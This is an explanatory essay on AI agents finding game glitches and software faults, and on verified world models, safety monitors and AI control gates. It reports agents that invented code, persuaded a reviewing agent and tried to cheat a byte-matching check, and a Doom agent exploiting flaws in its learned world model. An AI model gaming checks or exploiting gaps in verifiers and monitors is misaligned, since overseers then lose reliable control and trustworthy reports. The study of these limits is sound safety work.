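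The exact match matters because agents can write convincing code that is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann had agents rebuild the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. In the first month, the agents wrote readable code but invented some of the logic and removed other parts. A reviewing agent let this through, partly because the other agents' code comments persuaded it that the changes were justified. Heumann then added a program that compares each function with the original, byte by byte, and had to stop the agents from cheating it. After three months, they had rebuilt 99 per cent of the functions, and 83 per cent matched. Anyone looking for glitches in the unmatched functions could find errors that the real game doesn't have, or miss ones that it does.

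Decompiled code can also reveal rules that players haven't worked out. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, a Russian news article, reports that agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reproduced a test version of Resident Evil 4 exactly in under a week. The code contained the formula for the game's hidden difficulty level, which speedrunners had been trying to find for 20 years. In the code, the game's random numbers also start from the same value every time and repeat after 8,064 draws. Neither fact is a glitch, but a speedrunner could use both to plan a route.

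### A crash in NetHack

The best-documented glitch that an agent found in 2026 is in NetHack, a dungeon game that runs in a text window and has public source code. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for faults in version 5.0. Within a few hours it found a way to crash the game at any moment, which Thacker used to copy items.

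1. The player widens the text window to 65,529 columns. NetHack cuts the width down to a 16-bit number, so anything above 32,767 becomes negative, and 65,529 becomes −7.
2. The game reserves too little memory for the window and writes past the end of it. When the player returns the window to its normal size, the game crashes.
3. To copy an item, the player drops it, goes down to the next level and causes the crash while the game is waiting for a key press. By then, the game has saved the old level with the item on the floor, but its last saved record of the player still has the item in the player's bag.
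4. When the game recovers from the crash, it combines the two files, and the player has two of the item.

The number wraps round as Mario's coordinates do in a parallel universe. Thacker did this on the main public server and copied wands that grant wishes. Other players complained about the flood of wishes, and the developers fixed the fault, then closed a workaround to their first fix. By then he had enough items to summon and kill many krakens, which took him to the top of the server's leaderboard for that version with 29,926,212 points.

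The developers' repairs confirm that the fault was real, but the model wasn't the first to suspect that part of the program. A year earlier, an expert player called Demo had asked whether the window's dimensions could cause trouble. Thacker shows the model's report on the whole trick but doesn't say whose idea the copying was. The fault may also have been new in version 5.0, so the case doesn't show that an agent can find what decades of players have missed.

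The trick also depends on resizing the window, which an agent editing button presses would never have tried. Like opening the graphics menu in Resident Evil 7, it isn't a move in the game.

### Fiedler's warning

Glenn Fiedler writes networking code for games. In July 2026 he asked Claude Fable 5 to check four of his open-source libraries, netcode, reliable, serialize and yojimbo. They were more than ten years old, hundreds of released games used them, and he had believed they were secure. According to Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, the model found serious bugs in all four. It identified the code that read data from the network and traced what would happen if someone sent bad data. An attacker could have crashed a game server remotely.

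Fiedler spent two weeks and about $5,000 on the repairs. The model wrote them, and he estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long without it. He published a list of the bugs and warned every developer whose program reads outside data to run the same check. He recommends the prompt "Please audit this codebase and tell me any bugs you find."

His account is strong evidence that the model found real faults, since he knew the code better than anyone and had expected it to find nothing. His further claim that every multiplayer game is now vulnerable goes well beyond the evidence from four libraries. Takahashi quotes other developers who share his concern, but they don't report checks of their own. The bugs are faults in how a program handles messages, not glitches in the speedrunner's sense, and someone speedrunning alone would never encounter them.

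A single check also doesn't find every fault. AI Engineer (2026), an account of a conference talk, describes how the programmer Yegge asked Fable to secure a game he had worked on for thirty years. The result was reassuring, but the model had missed vulnerabilities. Neither Fiedler nor Yegge could know how many faults remained, so their cases don't show what share of faults a model finds.

### Which errors a reader of code can recognise

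The faults in NetHack and in Fiedler's libraries are a kind that programmers know well. A program that writes past the end of its memory is wrong whatever its makers intended, so the model didn't need information about how the game should behave. The object overflow in Super Mario Bros. is the same kind of fault.

Quake's acceleration rule is different, because a reader can't call it an error without knowing what id intended. The backwards long jump falls in between. A careful reader would notice that the code caps only Mario's forward speed, but would still have to work out that he can build up backward speed on a flight of stairs.

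Finding a fault is also only the first step toward a glitch that players can use. On the TASVideos forum, Personman quotes an article whose writer looked quickly through the source of Super Mario 64 and found that the game writes to the wrong place in memory if its sound setting number is too large. The writer saw that this could disable part of the title screen's code, but gave up trying to exploit it. threecreepio knew of the faulty routine in Super Mario Bros. from the start, and needed about a year to turn it into a working method with others. There seems to be no first-hand account yet of an agent turning a fault in an old console game into a usable glitch.

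## What game glitches show about verified world models, and what they do not

A language model that audits a program may miss some of its faults. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a certain kind of fault can't occur, whatever the inputs. Engineers have done this for some small, important programs. Some AI safety researchers want to go further and prove things about how an AI system will affect its surroundings, which requires a mathematical description of those surroundings.

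### The proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that put a three-part gate between an AI system and the world.

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system's output meets the specification according to the world model.

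Only outputs that pass the check take effect. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about its output, not its inner workings. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other parts, the road, the weather and how other drivers behave, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give enough assurance, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their scale of verifiers runs from 0 to 10 and puts fuzzers at levels 4 and 5. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it hasn't covered. Most searches that have turned up glitches, by people or by machines, would rank at 5 or below.

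The world model can be a conservative overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. People are hard to predict, for example, so the model could contain a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A plan that is safe in such a model is also safe in reality, provided the model leaves out nothing that matters.

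### A proof about Mario's long jump

Super Mario 64 shows how a model can leave something out. Suppose someone wants to prove that Mario's speed never exceeds 48 units per frame, the cap on forward long jumps. This is false because Mario gains a little speed in mid-air and can land at about 52. A more careful specification would say that Mario never starts a long jump at more than 48 in either direction.

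Let v be his speed just before the jump, negative if he is moving backwards, and v′ his speed just after it starts. The game calculates

v′ = min(1.5v, 48).

Now suppose the modeller assumes that Mario's speed is never negative. The smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, so v′ is at most 48. Because v isn't negative, v′ isn't either, and 48 limits his speed in both directions. This proof is correct and covers every level, every list of inputs and any number of jumps, so no search inside this model would find an exception.

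The real game has negative speeds. If v is below −32, then v′ is below −48 and the claim is false. The backwards long jump works this way. If a gate used this model to check an AI system's actions, the system could submit a list of inputs that make Mario jump backwards up a flight of stairs. The verifier would approve the list, because a valid proof shows that Mario never exceeds the limit in the model. In the game, he would shoot through a locked door.

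A better modeller might include negative speeds but consider only level ground, where a long jump lasts 31 frames. If Mario starts a jump with a backward speed of 16 or less, the multiplication raises it to 24 at most. Drag brings it back to 16 within ten frames, long before he lands, so the next jump also starts from 16 or less. By induction, no backward jump begins faster than 24. This proof is correct too, but its conclusion is false in the game, which has stairs where Mario can land before drag slows him enough.

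A cautious modeller would leave the length of a jump open and allow any number of frames from one upwards. Now the proof fails, and a solver can produce a counterexample. Mario starts at a backward speed of 15.99 and makes one-frame jumps. He lands at 23.1 and then at 33.9, so his third jump begins at 50.8. The modeller learns this without knowing anything about stairs, lifts or low ceilings, and could then repair the code by adding a lower limit:

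v′ = max(−48, min(1.5v, 48)).

With this line, the claim holds for every v and needs no assumption about the level. Nintendo's fix, which stops Mario when he lands from a backward long jump, would need a longer proof. The modeller would have to show that no other source of backward speed, such as riding a turtle shell on a steep slope, can carry over into a long jump.

The cautious model can raise false alarms, because it would report the same failure in a game with only flat floors, where no player could cause it. Caution also helps only with the things the modeller thought to leave open. Someone who allowed for negative speeds and short jumps might still treat Mario's coordinates as ordinary numbers, and could then prove that he can never stand where the level has no floor. That proof would not hold for the real game, because of the parallel universes.

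### The argument from glitches

This example suggests a general argument against relying on verified world models. *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, an essay on Gwern's website, mentions tool-assisted speedruns as an analogy for AI risk, but only in a parenthesis. The critics of guaranteed safety discussed below argue mainly from engineering and biology, so the argument from glitches has to be pieced together.

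1. People who studied small, fixed programs for decades, often with the code in front of them, still failed to predict what those programs could do.
2. A world model for a real task describes something that nobody can read as code, so it will probably contain errors too, and some will be hard to find.
3. An AI system that searches through many plans will tend to find the ones that depend on those errors.
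4. A proof based on the model therefore gives less assurance than it appears to.

The record of old games supports the first step well. The strongest example is the search for code execution in Super Mario Bros. The players who ruled it out in 2025 argued that it couldn't be done through invalid enemy types, and they treated that route as the only one. The level-ground proof about Mario's speed makes a similar assumption.

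Dragster is a more encouraging case, because MrWint could correct Omnigamer's model by reading the program again, and the proven limit still held. Checking a model of a power grid or a hospital is harder, because engineers can compare it only with measurements and theory.

Inferences from games to larger systems are less certain, because a model can be much simpler than the thing it describes. For example, a proof that a machine stays below a certain temperature doesn't need to track each atom. The number of errors in a model depends on how much it has to describe, and a narrow specification may need only a small model. Super Mario 64's physics is complicated partly because players can do so many different things.

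Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, used a premise very like the third step in a comment under a defence of the proposal. He wrote that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, and concluded that any system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. The record of game glitches gives his premise some support. But the premise also applies to the world model, since a gap in the model is a vulnerability that a powerful system could find.

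Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world is not too complex to model. The most worrying AI systems, they say, are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. That may be true of long, deliberate plans, but it doesn't cover exploits that need no understanding, such as the one the Q*bert network found by accident.

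### Where the comparison breaks down

A game can stand for either the world or the model of it, and the consequences differ. If the game stands for the world, the model is the designers' idea of how the game behaves. A glitch, such as the backwards long jump, is then something the world allows but the model excludes. The danger is that a harm happens after a proof has ruled it out.

If the game stands for the world model, then an exploit is something the model allows and reality doesn't. Speedrunners rarely face this problem because they only need an exploit to work in the game. The nearest parallel is a run that succeeds only on an emulator, like the Mega Man run that fails on a real console. An AI system that planned with a faulty model would similarly produce plans that pass the check and then fail in use, which is dangerous if a plan is meant to keep a power grid stable.

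A proof also covers every possible course of events in the model, while players and fuzzers only sample them. The long time it took to find some glitches is therefore evidence about the limits of searching, but tells us little about proof. Someone who tried to prove that the search for a free object slot in Super Mario Bros. always stays inside its list would have failed at once, in 1985 or at any time since. For errors of this kind, the history of glitches supports using verification.

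Engineers have some practical evidence that this works. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American project. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real machines, one of them a piloted helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much labour that they were practical only for small programs, and Ammann hopes AI agents will change that.

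The British programme has moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses that involve physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that his leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall, and that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover all cases. ARIA and Ammann attribute the change to the speed of AI progress and fading prospects for an international agreement on such gates. They don't say that physical world models had failed, so the change is weak evidence for the critics.

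A verified program still runs on hardware that the proof may not describe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about Super Mario Bros. would similarly have to allow for any value the graphics chip might return.

Game physics is also an unfair sample of what careful modellers can do. Nintendo's programmers needed a fast result that felt good to play, and they did not have to prove anything. An engineer responsible for safety would not have left id Software's fix for strafe jumping switched off because it felt bad in play. The best-known glitches also come from the games that most people have searched, so the error counts for those games do not apply to other software.

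Knowing one game's glitches helps little with the next game, a point Gwern's essay makes about speedrunning in general. The next game will probably have integer overflows too, but in different places and with different effects. Someone modelling a chemical plant can learn from Super Mario 64 that signs and number ranges deserve attention, but not where the plant's model is wrong.

### Cautious bounds and monitors in the physical world

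Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises the proposal on this point. He argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols and that engineers have never obtained one about a machine's behaviour in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so even perfect software would have cut that rate only to about 40 per cent.

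He also doubts that anyone could model the threats that worry people most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A reader commenting under the essay objects that this demands far more than anyone proposed, since one of the proposal's examples was a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a system that would judge the risk of any sequence, so Dickson's criticism applies to part of what they wrote.

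Nora Ammann answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says a safety model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it isn't infectious. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the same kind of false alarm as reporting a glitch in a game with only level floors.

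The virus example has the same weak point as the proofs about Mario, because it relies on the claim that those proteins are the only way in. Dickson points out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. This doesn't refute Ammann's claim, which is only about infection. But anyone who read the result as "this sequence is safe" would make the same mistake as the modeller who assumed level ground.

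Omohundro prefers not to model biology at all. A safety board would approve a list of harmless sequences, and the gate would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The world model would then describe just one machine, which people can design to be simple. The machine also couldn't make anything new until the board had approved it.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan of n steps that passes the check is safe with a probability of at least

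(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and thirty steps a second, the probability this bound guarantees falls to about 90 per cent after an hour and about 7 per cent after a day. Short plans and frequent new checks help a great deal.

Estimating ε is harder than using it. Someone watching ordinary players of Super Mario 64 would hardly ever see a long jump start above 48, and might conclude that the level-ground model was almost perfect. A player who wants speed makes the exception happen up to 15 times a second. An estimate from ordinary use therefore doesn't predict the model's error during a search for plans, and the bound holds only if ε also covers the situations that the chosen plan leads to.

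The proposal's other safeguard is a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted. If they differ, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. Its designers had trouble modelling the bat's soft rubber, so they approximated it with three extra springs. They had no proven limit on the error, but a monitor could detect when the ball didn't move as predicted.

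Monitoring would have caught the false models of Mario early. A monitor using the never-negative model would raise an alarm the first time Mario moved backwards, long before anyone discovered a trick. One using the level-ground model would do so the first time a long jump ended early on a staircase. Both happen in ordinary play, so the modeller would soon have to correct either model. The overflow in Super Mario Bros. would be much harder to catch, because its first effect is invisible and the final takeover lasts only a fifth of a second.

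A comment under Ammann's post, apparently by the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, calls the proposal "vaporware". The comment supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the name, since the guarantee depends on the model being right. The monitor checks whether it is, and the whole arrangement gives good odds rather than certainty. More seriously, the comment expresses doubt that anyone can build a model that is both sound and tight enough to approve useful plans. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a model in an open setting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models as a goal and says they "remain challenging to construct".

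The specification can also be wrong. Some players had come to rely on strafe jumping, so a proof that it was impossible would have guaranteed something they did not want. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that programs that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the form right but often get the meaning wrong. Monitoring was the only method in the survey that companies already use in live products, and its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

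### Agents that practise in a learned world model

Researchers have watched agents exploit errors in world models. A learned world model is usually a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and an agent can practise inside its predictions instead of in the real environment. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way on a level of Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The network learned the game from recordings of random play.

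The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the predicted game from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could sometimes make it vanish by moving. When the predictions were least random, the agent survived for 2,086 steps on average in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Its strategy worked only in the predicted game, much as some speedrun tricks work only in an emulator.

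As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't reliably exploit any particular flaw. At the best setting, it survived for 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. With still more randomness, the predicted game became too hard to learn from and the real score fell to 753. Adding randomness is a crude form of the cautious model and has a similar drawback.

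*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research since then, including work on robots and cars, and describes the same basic problem. A planner tends to choose the actions whose results the model overrates. To see why, suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9. Searching more plans makes the chosen plan's error larger, even though the model hasn't changed.

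Small errors can also build up, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Researchers have tried several defences.

- MBPO, a method from 2019, lets the agent imagine only a few steps ahead from situations that really occurred.
- MOPO and MOReL, from 2020, learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO lowers the reward where the model is uncertain, and MOReL treats unfamiliar situations as failures.
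- COMBO, from 2021, doesn't rely on the model's uncertainty. It lowers the estimated value of imagined actions that lie outside the recorded data.

Each has a weakness, as the Mario example would suggest. Looking only a few steps ahead does not detect dangers further off. Penalties for uncertainty work only if the model's uncertainty estimates show where it is unreliable, and Wang and colleagues cite COMBO's finding that these estimates can be too poor to help. They also point out that the estimates can be accurate on average and still be wrong for the plans the agent selects, which is the same difficulty as estimating ε.

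Most of these studies measure how well an agent does its task, often in simulation. Wang and colleagues say the studies don't show how often such errors would cause accidents in real use. The networks also rank near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, where an opaque trained simulator is at level 1 and a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. An audited model should have fewer errors for an agent to find. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate models of human users, economies or ecosystems by hand, so models in those areas would have to come at least partly from machine learning.
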